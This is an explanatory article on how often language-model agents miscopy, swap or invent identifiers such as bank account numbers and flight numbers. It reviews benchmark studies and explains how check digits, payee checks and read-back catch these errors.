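# Copying identifiers exactly: how often language model agents get them wrong, and how payee checks, check digits and read-back catch the errors

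## What does it mean to copy an identifier faithfully, and how can an agent fail?

An identifier is a string that picks out one account, record, person or place, such as a bank account number, order ID, hospital record number or cryptocurrency wallet address. Much office work consists of copying identifiers from one place to another, such as from an invoice to a payment form or from an email to a customer database. People have always made mistakes when doing this, and banks and hospitals have designed checks around those mistakes. Language models now do some of this work by writing the identifier out again, so they can also get it wrong.

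A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives about four characters per token as a rule of thumb for English. Its examples also show that small differences in the text produce different tokens, as with "red" and "Red". The model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it.

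An agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools over several steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe it as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program that assembles the text the model reads, runs the tools and keeps track of the work. The model only writes text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to a program with named arguments such as an account number and an amount. In Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, a tool call consists of the tool's name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a plain-text format for named fields), and the application extracts those arguments and runs the operation. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application then sends the tool's output back to the model, which reads it before writing its next message.

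### One payment, from invoice to bank

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might receive an invoice for £1,840 with the bank details GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. This is an IBAN (International Bank Account Number), a format that 89 countries used by the end of 2024. The account is fictitious but the structure is real. GB is the country, and 82 is a pair of check digits computed from the rest of the string. WEST identifies the bank, 123456 is the sort code (the British number for a bank branch) and 98765432 is the account number.

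The harness turns the invoice into text and gives it to the model, along with an instruction to pay and a description of the payment tool. The model finds the amount and the IBAN, GB82WEST12345698765432, and starts to write the tool call. It writes the IBAN by predicting one token at a time, because it has no way to copy and paste it from the invoice. The harness passes on whatever string the model produces. The bank returns a confirmation, and the agent reports that it has paid the supplier.

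An agent can drop the spaces from an IBAN and still copy it faithfully, because people print IBANs in groups of four while computers send them without spaces. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the copy task as reproducing the exact input string, possibly with minor adaptations to a required output format. Which adaptations are harmless depends on the kind of identifier. Once these are allowed for, the usual score is exact match, which counts a copy as right only if every character agrees with the source, so a 22-character IBAN with one wrong character scores zero. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this standard with the semantic faithfulness that most work on source-based writing aims at. A summary can reword its source and still be faithful, but an API key (in effect a password that one program presents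 to another) doesn't work if one character is wrong.

### Why context does not repair a wrong digit

Readers can often correct a small error in prose from context. Someone who reads "please pay withn 30 days" supplies the missing letter, often without noticing, because hardly any other word would fit. But if the number 98765432 is miscopied as 98765431, a reader who has only the wrong version has no reason to doubt it, because nothing else on the invoice makes the correct number more plausible.

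An identifier that is slightly wrong may also belong to someone else. An eight-digit number has 72 neighbours that differ from it in a single digit (eight places, nine alternatives in each). If a bank branch had issued a tenth of its possible numbers at random, about seven of those 72 would be somebody's account. Check digits restore some redundancy, and a bank can test them before it sends any money, but many identifiers have no check digits.

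Scottish Financial News' *And finally… Wrong number* reports that Peter Teich, a pensioner, gave his solicitor a slightly wrong sort code, and his inheritance of £193,000 went to a stranger, who refused to return it. Teich found out only because his sister had received her share and he had not. The bank, Barclays, blamed him for the error and offered £25 as a gesture of goodwill.

British law is similar. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment that follows the "unique identifier" counts as correctly executed, even if the customer also supplied other details, such as the payee's name. If the identifier was wrong, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it is not liable for the misdirected payment. So when an agent makes a bank payment, the identifier in its tool call almost entirely determines where the money goes.

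Even so, short identifiers are not especially hard to copy. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones, where the neighbouring characters no longer show which occurrence the model has reached. An IBAN is much closer to a random string, but the rare copying error is hard to notice.

### Miscopy, swap and fabrication

An agent miscopies an identifier when it changes, drops, adds or reformats some of the characters. For example, it might write GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 82 when the last two digits on the invoice are 32. Zhang and colleagues tested small open models on long passages and found two characteristic errors. Sometimes the model put a plausible but wrong token in the middle of the passage, and sometimes it failed to stop and kept copying past the end. On an invoice, the second error would produce an IBAN with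 the first characters of the next line added to the end.

Some copying errors look like formatting changes. If the supplier's account number were 01234567, an agent might drop the leading zero. A tool can force this error by declaring the account number as a number instead of a string, because JSON does not permit leading zeros in numbers. Letter case matters for some identifiers but not others. An IBAN in lower case still identifies the same account, although a strict exact match would mark it wrong. In many software systems, however, two IDs that differ only in the case of one letter refer to different records.

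In a swap, the agent uses a different real identifier in place of the right one. Suppose the same batch includes an invoice from an Irish supplier, with the IBAN IE64 IRCE 9205 0112 3456 78. If the agent puts that number into the payment for the British supplier, it has copied every character faithfully from its context and the check digits are valid, but the money goes to the wrong firm. People make this mistake too. The British Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 4767140* concerns a Barclays customer who needed money abroad to buy a car and asked in his branch for his IBAN. The adviser thought all IBANs were the same and gave him the adviser's own. The money went to the adviser's account while the customer waited in Europe for ten days.

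An agent can also make a swap before it copies anything, by choosing the wrong record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated retail service a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup tool returned that second customer first, agents built on earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The agents copied the ID correctly, but it belonged to the wrong customer, so better copying would not have prevented the error.

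Miscopies and swaps can be hard to tell apart afterwards. *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical refund that goes to acct_7H9j2 when the customer's record is acct_7H9j3. The model may have got the last character wrong or copied a neighbouring ID whole. A swap is the better guess if the other ID was in the model's context; otherwise, the agent made a miscopy that happened to match a live account. The distinction matters for prevention because check digits can catch many miscopies but cannot catch a swap to another customer's valid number.

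A fabrication is an identifier that appears nowhere in the agent's sources. Agents typically fabricate one when a value is missing. For example, an invoice refers to "our usual account", the payment tool requires an IBAN, and the model makes one up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from a manufacturing system. Asked about quality problems at the bonding station, an agent queried the database for a station called BOND-1. No such station existed; the bonding station's ID was S4. The query returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality there was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

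The payment can also go wrong in a fourth way, without any copying error. A fraudster sends an invoice in the supplier's name with the fraudster's own IBAN, and the agent copies all 22 characters correctly. The copy is correct under exact match and passes any safeguard that compares the tool call with the invoice, because the invoice itself is false. Catching this takes evidence from outside the invoice, such as bank details on file from earlier payments or a check before payment that the supplier's name matches the account holder's. The Payment Services Regulations also treat fraud separately, in that their rule about unique identifiers does not affect certain other duties a bank may owe when a payment follows fraud or dishonesty.

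### Loud failures and silent errors

If the agent leaves a digit out of the IBAN, the failure is loud because the bank's software rejects the payment and returns an error message. A silent error is a wrong value that the receiving system accepts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, their study of tool calls that change on the way to a program. They call a change silent when the result returned to the agent contains neither an error flag nor a message that the program could not parse the call.

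Whether an error is reported or passes unnoticed depends heavily on the receiving system. If Chethan's agent had looked up station BOND-1 by its ID, a well-built tool would have reported that no such station existed. But a database search for defects at BOND-1 is a valid query that returns nothing, and "no defects" was a natural reading of that result. *The Hallucinated Tool Argument That Passed Schema Validation* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that format checks catch malformed identifiers but miss those that are well-formed but wrong. A 21-character British IBAN fails, while the Irish supplier's IBAN passes every format check.

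Agents are also worse at noticing silent errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an open error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a believable wrong value. An open error can also lead to a silent one. In the same blog post, an engineer argues, without measurements, that a model which reads "order not found" will probably assume it got the digits wrong and try a similar number. The danger is that one of those guesses may match a real order.

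A wrong value can also come from the harness, the software that passes the model's calls to other programs. Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 command-line calls from developers' working sessions on Windows, and found that one tool in the coding agent Claude Code altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Among the calls whose backslashes it changed, 80.7% ran the wrong action with no reported error. An IBAN would probably pass through such a tool unchanged because it contains no backslashes or quotation marks, but a file path might not. The agent's log records what the model wrote and what came back, but not what the program received, so an investigator who reads only the log can easily mistake the harness's error for a miscopy by the model.

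### How a small error rate accumulates

Suppose that an agent gets each identifier wrong with probability *e*, and that a task involves *m* identifiers. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *e*)^*m*, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*.

With *e* = 0.1% and *m* = 50, this comes to about 4.9%. A firm that paid 50 invoices in one run every week could expect two or three runs a year to include a wrong account number. The chance of at least one error reaches one half at 693 identifiers.

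The formula assumes that errors are independent and that *e* stays constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions for the equivalent formula about steps in a long task, then shows that real models violate them. The models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a list, a task that differs from copying but is just as repetitive. Accuracy fell as the task went on, even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, and it fell further when they replaced them with wrong ones. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the planted mistakes. An error rate measured on a single short copy may therefore be too low for the fiftieth identifier in a long session.

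When errors cluster, the same average error rate affects fewer runs. Suppose 99 runs in 100 are free of errors, and in the remaining one an odd invoice layout makes the agent get each identifier wrong with probability 10%. The average rate is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of runs contain an error, and each of those contains about five. For a given average rate, the chance of at least one error in a run can never exceed *e* times *m*, here 5%, and independent errors come close to that limit. Pooled figures cannot show whether errors are clustered or independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar point about how often agents fail as tasks get longer: data from many different tasks cannot separate a failure rate that changes during a task from differences between the tasks themselves.

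The formula also counts every error alike, although a payment that the bank rejects can usually be sent again with the right number. For misdirected payments, *e* should be the rate of silent errors alone. If the bank's checks stopped nine in ten wrong IBANs, and the agent then went back to the invoice instead of guessing, the chance of at least one misdirected payment in the run of 50 would drop from 4.9% to about 0.5%.

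## How often do models miscopy when copying is the whole task?

Researchers have to measure the error rate *e* in that formula. In the simplest test, bare copying, they put a string in the prompt, ask the model to write it out again and compare the two. The model doesn't have to find the right invoice or choose a tool, so nearly all of its mistakes are copying mistakes. Five papers from 2026 report such tests, with scores from almost 100% to zero. Differences between strings explain more of that range than differences between models do.

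### Random strings

The random strings in *Copying Under Repetition* are the ones most like an account number. The shortest had 30 lower-case letters, eight characters more than a British IBAN, and the longest had 3,000. Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each received 50 strings at each of five lengths and copied them almost without error. Most of what a model wrote around the string didn't count as an error, because a script removed quotation marks, spaces and introductory words before scoring. If several lines of letters remained, the script kept the one closest in length to the original. A payment tool would use the whole argument without this cleanup.

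Zhang and colleagues used much longer strings that mix upper- and lower-case letters, digits and symbols such as + and /. They generated 250 fake private keys in the format of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, and asked models to repeat each key with its line breaks intact. The example they print has more than 600 characters even with its middle left out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of the 250 keys exactly, GPT-4.1-nano 203 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 196. GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite are small, cheap models from 2025, although the paper calls all three frontier models. The table gives the three models' scores on all four of the paper's tasks, along with those of three small open models.

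| Model | Random keys (250 items) | Code (229) | Scientific passages (145) | Contract clauses (141) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 97.4% | 77.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.2% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 78.4% | 90.8% | 80.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 80.3% | 77.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 54.1% | 68.3% | 5.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% | 96.1% | 41.4% | 19.1% |

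*Exact-match scores of unaided models, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The ranking of the models changes from column to column. Ministral-8B came last on the keys but copied 96.1% of the code snippets, just behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A good score on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that a model will copy another kind well.

Some failures on keys involved only one character. In one that Zhang and colleagues traced, the model wrote a lower-case p where the key had a capital P, and copied everything around it correctly. Scores also depended a little on the software that ran the model. Qwen3-8B correctly copied 67.2% of the keys under the standard setup, 68.4% under one popular serving program and 69.2% under another, a difference of up to five keys. So a firm that changes its hosting without changing its model may get a slightly different error rate.

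If errors were independent and equally likely at every character, a model that copied 81.2% of 600-character keys correctly would get about 0.8% of 22-character IBANs wrong. The same calculation gives 0.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 0.03% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are rough estimates. The keys were longer than 600 characters, which would lower all three figures, and some of the failures may have been lost line breaks, which an IBAN doesn't have. But each key was the only one in its prompt, and error rates could be higher for an agent that pays a batch of invoices and has many similar numbers in its context.

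### Passages whose ends the model must find

Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied only 79 of the 141 contract items correctly, but the task involved much more than copying. The model had to find several clauses by their headings, stop at the end of each, keep the line breaks and indentation, and put everything into a JSON object. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the correct answer includes a stray document number in the middle of a sentence, apparently left over from a page footer, and a model that removed it would fail the item.

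Further training on examples of the task raised the three small open models' scores from 6–19% to 90–99%. Their low scores were probably due more to unfamiliar task conventions than to an inability to copy a clause.

Some of the scientific passages may be faulty test items. The three commercial models all scored between 77% and 80% on the passages, although they were more than 20 points apart on the keys. In the printed example, the source contains a citation number that the reference answer leaves out, so a model that copied the source exactly would fail.

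The wording of the instruction also affected scores. On the scientific passages, Qwen3-8B scored 77.2% with the original instruction, 77.9% with one paraphrase and 55.9% with a second. On code, the second paraphrase raised its score from 80.3% to 89.5%.

A mild form of the boundary problem occurs when a reference number runs into other text. In "INV-2291/B due 30 June", for example, the model must determine whether "/B" is part of the number. The end of a British IBAN is easier to find because its length is fixed.

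### Strings that repeat themselves

The worst results for recent models come from repetitive strings. In June 2026 Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on strings made of only two symbols. They built some strings by writing a string, a random symbol and the same string again, then repeating the process on the result, so that every stretch recurs many times. In others, 95% of the symbols were the letter a and the rest were b. For each kind, the models copied 50 strings in each of five length bands, from 128 to 4,095 symbols.

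All five models got worse as the strings got longer, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. Truncation is an unlikely explanation, because the reply limits were at least twice the length of the string. Every request received a valid response, so the failures were wrong answers rather than lost connections. However, the researchers switched off the "thinking" mode of DeepSeek and Qwen, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and set Gemini's to low. The results are therefore limited evidence of what these models could do with more reasoning.

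Length and repetition both increase in that test, so Wen and colleagues held the length at 1,000 symbols and varied the repetition. They filled each string by repeating a block of four to ten symbols, then flipped individual symbols at random, with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when fewer symbols were flipped and more of the repetition survived.

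*Copying Under Repetition* reports the same weakness with letters. Besides random strings, the models received strings of one repeated letter and strings made of blocks that averaged 101 copies of a letter. Asked for 300 b's, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters. On other strings it stopped early or returned nothing. Of its 250 replies to each type of string, 69 were empty for single-letter strings, 43 for strings made of blocks, and none for random strings.

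Only one of the five papers, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), tests copying into a tool call, as an agent would do it. It tested two models on copying a sequence of identical items, separated by a delimiter such as a comma, into a tool's argument. Each model copied exactly up to a few hundred items, then began to make errors.

The paper is mainly about counting such items, and the errors in copying resembled those in counting. Past a model's limit, its count was often off by a round number, such as exactly 100, or was itself a round number regardless of the true total. If a tool received 300 items instead of 400, nothing would trigger an error message.

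Models start to miscount at shorter lengths than they start to miscopy. Across the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, the median limit for exact counting was 50 items. Claude Fable 5, one of the newer models, reached 317. In the 77 models that they ran with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Reasoning might affect copying differently.

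### Long lists of numbers

Firms keep many of their identifiers in lists, such as a payroll file with one account number per employee. Wen and colleagues gave the same five models lists of 200, 300, 400 and 500 numbers, with 50 lists of each length, and asked for each one back as a Python list, the form a program would use. The scoring script ignored spacing and formatting and checked only the numbers and their order, but every model still failed on a substantial share of the lists. The numbers were simulated sensor readings that repeated after every two to ten values, so even a list of 500 contained at most ten different numbers. This makes the test closer to the repetitive strings than to a payroll file.

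*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on copying lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals like 56745205.12641613782888039275, which has 29 characters. Each model had to write a short program that stored every number in its own variable. The researchers ran each model about 200 times at each length, half of them with a slightly different instruction. With 100 numbers, 909 of the 2,200 programs contained the whole list. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 programs did. On average, the programs contained 63% of the numbers from lists of 100, 16% from lists of 300 and 7% from lists of 500.

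These figures probably overstate how badly the models copy. In its best run at each length, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, output 269 numbers when the list had 300 and 271 when it had 500. The smaller gpt-oss-20b output 265 and 259. A limit on reply length would produce this pattern, because both models would run out of room at about the same point however long the list was. Haque and colleagues suspect such a limit but could not confirm it without the lengths of the raw replies.

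Truncated replies cannot explain all the failures, because in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% of those with 500, the program contained none of the numbers. The software may also have cut off part of the prompt, or the models may have lost track of the task. The models are also old, released between 2023 and 2025. The oldest, Code Llama, was more than two years old when the paper appeared.

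The short lists may be the more useful part of the study. gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, copied lists of 100 numbers without error in all of its roughly 200 runs. That is about 20,000 correct copies, each of a number longer than an IBAN. However, the researchers paired each model with an input file, so the runs may have reused the same 100 numbers.

The scoring was also lenient, because it checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the program. A number with an extra digit on the end would pass, and so would two numbers that had been swapped. In a payroll file, swapping two account numbers would send two people's wages to the wrong accounts.

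On the short lists, errors also clustered differently from model to model. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both missed about 0.3% of the numbers. But the smaller model left something out in 5.5% of its runs and the larger one in 33.5%, so a bad run lost between five and six numbers on average with the smaller model and one with the larger. DeepSeek-R1 70B failed as rarely as the small Llama, but its bad runs lacked nearly half the list on average. A reader would quickly notice that half a list is missing, but could easily overlook one missing number in a hundred.

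### Which results apply to an account number?

The results on random strings are the best guide to how often a model will miscopy a single account number. The strongest models tested copied these strings correctly at least 99% of the time, even when they were dozens of times longer than an IBAN. The failures on two-symbol strings and long runs of one letter have little bearing on an ordinary invoice.

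Some identifiers do contain runs of the same character, though. The standard example of a Seychelles IBAN, SC18 SSCB 1101 0000 0000 0000 1497 USD, has twelve zeros in a row. That is far shorter than the run of 300 letters on which Qwen3.5 failed, but none of the five papers tests a short run inside an otherwise varied string, so an agent that handles such numbers needs to be tested on them separately.

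The list results matter when an agent copies a whole file in one go. A single tool call containing 500 account numbers is long enough for the model to lose its place or reach its output limit. A model can copy short inputs well and still fail on long ones. Wen and colleagues trained a small model of standard design on strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. It correctly copied 99.6% of test strings at that length, 26.8% at 2,000 symbols and none at 4,000. Fifty separate payments may therefore be safer than one call with fifty account numbers, although none of these papers compares the two.

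The tests also leave out much of what an agent does. The random strings came alone in a short prompt, while an agent may have read dozens of documents before it writes the number, and may also have to drop spaces or add a country code. The tested models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were current in June 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. These may well copy more accurately, but there is so little room for improvement on random strings that a test of 50 could hardly detect it.

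### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose that a model copies *n* strings and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of such a clean test would be (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is close to exp(−*en*) when *e* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *en* reaches about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. Any error rate above

3/*n*

would therefore have produced at least one mistake in 95 tests out of 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

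A model that copies all 50 strings in a test correctly could still have an error rate as high as 6%. At that rate, a firm that pays 50 invoices a week would send about three payments a week to the wrong account number. *Copying Under Repetition* tests each model on 250 random strings across five lengths, and a model that copied all of them correctly could still have an error rate as high as 1.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on two of 250 keys, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.9% for its error rate.

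These bounds are much too loose for payments. The example in the previous section assumed an error rate of 0.1%, and even that figure would take 3,000 copies without an error to support. The firm makes about 2,600 payments a year. To expect no more than one wrong number in ten years, it would need an error rate of at most 1 in 26,000, which would take 78,000 copies without an error to support. A test of that size is manageable because a program can generate the account numbers and score the replies, and each reply is only a few dozen tokens long.

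The strings would have to differ, however. Researchers often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token at every step. At that setting, a model that copies a string correctly once will nearly always do so again, so 3,000 correct copies of one account number are hardly more evidence than one copy. The same problem affects the 20,000 correct copies by gpt-oss-120b. If they all came from one list of 100 numbers, then by the rule of three the error rate on other numbers could still be as high as 3%.

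The test must also resemble the job, because the rule covers only the kind of string and prompt tested. A model that made no errors on tidy strings may still miscopy an IBAN split over two lines of an invoice.

### How accurate are people?

People make copying errors too, and clinical researchers measure them because a wrong value in a trial's database can distort its results. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data from a form, and 0.14% when two people typed the same form independently and someone resolved the differences.

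Clinical fields are often shorter than an IBAN (a date, a weight, a code for yes or no), so a typist would probably get more than 0.29% of IBANs wrong. The clinical error rates still give a rough benchmark. By the rule of three, a model would have to copy about 1,000 strings without error to show that it beats a single typist at 0.29%, and more than 2,000 to show that it beats double entry. With 50 strings at each length, or 250 keys in all, the tests of random strings are too small to show either, even if a model gets a perfect score.

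Typing from a form is comparable to a bare copying test because the value is already in front of the typist. When people had to find the value in a patient's medical record before entering it, the pooled error rate was 6.57%, more than twenty times the rate for typing from a form.

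## How often do agents use a wrong identifier in working tasks?

In working tasks, agents have to find an identifier before they can copy it. They search a database, choose between similar records and carry the result through several steps before writing it into a tool call. Sometimes nobody has supplied the value.

Published error rates for such tasks run from about 2% to 81%, partly because researchers count different things. In one large collection of coding runs, 44% contained at least one invalid call, but only 8% of calls were invalid. Some rates also include missing rows, wrong data types and other faults that have little to do with identifiers.

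### When nobody gave the agent the value

The manufacturing agent looked up the nonexistent station BOND-1 during the development of a factory analytics product. Chethan then ran an experiment to find out how often this happens. A simulator produced 30 days of records for each of five factories and a warehouse. An agent running on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, could query the records through twelve database tools. It received 72 questions, one for each tool at each site, worded as a production manager might ask them, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?" To answer that one, it had to give the tool the station's code, S4.

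In one condition the tools accepted any text as an identifier, and the model invented one in 31 of the 72 calls (43%). The invented identifiers looked sensible, like TABLET-PRESS-1 for a pharmaceutical plant or CNC-BAY-A for a machining area. Four of them caused a database error. The other 27 (87%) were silent errors. They returned no rows, and the agent took this to mean that there was no data or that there were no problems. The rate of invented identifiers varied little between sites, from four calls in twelve at the warehouse to six in twelve at the pharmaceutical and food plants.

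The true failure rate may have been higher. According to Chethan, the model used a real identifier in only 14 of the 72 calls, and three of those 14 were correct for a different site. Subtracting the 14 matches and the 31 fabrications leaves 27 calls. The results table lists these as valid queries that returned nothing, but the text gives 27 as the number of fabrications that returned nothing. If only 14 calls matched a real identifier, about 80% of the 72 calls failed.

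In the other condition, each tool gave the model a list of valid identifiers with information about what they stood for. The model chose correctly all 72 times. By the rule of three, its error rate could still have been as high as about 4%. The lists of stations were also short, with six entries for most sites.

The 43% measures how often one model filled in a missing identifier instead of reporting that it was missing, not how often it made copying errors. Without the list, the agent had no reliable way of knowing that the bonding station was S4. Other models may do this less. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* examines a related kind of fabrication, calls to tools that do not exist. It found 14 cases in 973 among Qwen3 models and none among the Anthropic models it tested.

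Models also fill in missing addresses in blockchain transactions. In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to turn plain-English requests into Ethereum transactions, based on 300 days of real activity. A transaction must include the address of the contract (a program on the blockchain) that will carry it out. The researchers gave every model an address book of common tokens and services, so that none would lose marks for not remembering their addresses. The book left out less common contracts. When a request named a dispute contract without giving its address, Ministral 14B wrote the null address, which is all zeros. On Ethereum, a call to an address with no program succeeds, but nothing happens.

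Pan and colleagues print this as an example and give no rate for wrong or invented addresses. Their strictest score, the share of single transactions that a model got completely right, doesn't provide that rate, because many failures had nothing to do with addresses. The models scored at most 6% without worked examples in the prompt and between 19% and 42% with three similar examples. In one failure that the paper prints, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the recipient's address and the token's address correctly but failed on a minimum amount that the request had rounded and a deadline that the request had left out.

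The paper's tests on a copy of the blockchain show more about silent errors, where a transaction goes through but has a different effect from the original. These made up 1% to 8% of transactions without examples, depending on the model, and 1% to 5% with examples. They include both wrong amounts and wrong addresses, which the paper does not separate.

An agent can also give people a made-up account in an ordinary message, without any tool call. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, where customers paid through the app Venmo. Anthropic reported that, for a time, the model told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A safeguard that checks only tool call arguments would have missed this error.

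### When the value is already in the agent's context

Two studies tested an AI travel agent when its model had the right data and only had to pass it on. The agent finds flights that customers can pay for with airline points. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Tung Hoang of AwardWise, the company that runs the agent, replayed 50 queries in four conditions, for a total of 200 trials. In three conditions, the model received a list of flights and rewrote it for the customer, either as a text table or in one of two JSON formats. In the fourth, ordinary code delivered the list. When the model rewrote the list, 11–13% of the table cells were wrong.

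The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and the figure does not separate miscopies from swaps or fabrications. It probably also overstates how many cells the model changed. In a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) explains that this scoring method gives a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows. One missing flight makes every cell in the table count as wrong.

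The follow-up used 24 scripted conversations in which a customer searches for flights and then narrows the results, for example to afternoon departures. In one version of the agent, the model kept all the flights in its context and wrote out the ones that matched. This version, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 155 of 339 replies completely right (45.7%). In the other version, the model wrote only the filter settings, and ordinary code selected and displayed the flights. That version got 313 of 339 right (92.3%).

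Hoang also checked whether each flight number the model wrote had appeared in the data it received. The check covered 1,306 replies, some from before the company repaired a faulty prompt and some after.

| Flight numbers in the reply | Replies |
|---|---|
| All present in the data | 1,245 |
| Real number with parts changed, dropped or recombined | 25 |
| Invented, because the requested table was missing | 5 |
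| Invented, because there was no flight data at all | 31 |

*Replies that listed flights, from Hoang's follow-up study.*

Of these studies, this one comes closest to counting miscopies in a working task, because a flight number works much like an order ID. When the model had data, it corrupted at least one flight number in 25 of 1,275 replies, or 2.0%. Elsewhere in the paper, Hoang says all 25 were among the 943 replies written after the repair, which would make the rate 2.7%. In one reply, the model changed BR62 to BR68. In the worst case described, it garbled 24 of 103 rows. The rate per flight number was probably lower than the rate per reply, since a reply could list a hundred flights or more.

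The model invented flights in 36 replies, and in every one the table the customer had asked about was missing. In one conversation, a fault had stopped the search from running. When the customer asked for flights from London to Rome under 10,800 points, the model offered BA234 and VS123, neither of which the search should have returned. It then filtered these invented results for five more turns. The old prompt had encouraged such inventions. After the repair, they appeared only when the model had no flight data.

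The check on flight numbers cannot detect swaps, because a real flight passes even if the customer did not ask for it. Hoang examined 99 failed replies from a test that varied the size of the table. In 96, the rows were real and their contents almost entirely correct, but the reply contained the wrong set of flights. In one conversation, the model listed 55 of 74 matching flights. The customer then asked for the afternoon departures. There were 11, and the model returned 45. An agent that handled invoices this way would leave some suppliers unpaid and pay others before their invoices were due.

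The model's next reply was wrong 71.9% of the time after a wrong reply, compared with 31.4% after a correct one. Hoang's scoring missed some swaps at first because a reply with the right number of rows but the wrong flights could count as perfect. A stricter rule lowered the model's score slightly.

Accuracy fell sharply as the table grew. When Hoang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the first 5 rows of a table and asked for the afternoon departures, 15 of 18 replies were correct. With the first 100 rows, one of 18 was. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in six runs at each size up to 25 rows, but got half of its replies right at 198 rows. Models also failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini tended to produce broken JSON, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes left out the table while correctly stating how many flights it should have contained.

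Similar losses occur outside travel. According to Hoang, Laban and colleagues' *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that models corrupted about a quarter of document content over long workflows. The figure covers content in general, so it doesn't give a rate for identifiers.

### Wrong names and IDs in coding and office work

Coding agents refer to files, packages and functions by name. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 public runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on problems from real software projects. They looked for calls based on a false assumption about the project or the tools, such as that a file existed. Software picked out candidates, two of the researchers judged each one, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 such calls out of 120,801, or 7.9%.

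File paths are the nearest equivalent to account numbers here. Wrong files, folders and paths made up 4,157 of the invalid calls, or 3.4% of all calls. Another 4,023 involved missing Python packages, functions or similar names, and most of the rest broke the rules of a tool. About four in five of the runs failed at their task, but this hardly affects the overall rate, because 8.2% of calls were invalid in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

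The study does not separate miscopies from fabrications. In one example, the agent tried to import "env" from a module that offered only "Env". This was a miscopy if the agent had already read the correct name, or a fabrication if it was guessing. The count also leaves out swaps, such as opening the wrong file, because the agent makes no false assumption about what exists and the call succeeds.

Identifiers in office software look more like those in payments. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar, and gave nine models 224 tasks in them. In 147 of the tasks, the agent had to look up the identifiers it needed. Gemini 3 Flash then read the logs and labelled the errors. Of 3,955 usable runs, 43.3% contained at least one "parameter error". The rate ranged from 24.1% for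 DeepSeek-V3.2 to 80.9% for Llama 4 Scout.

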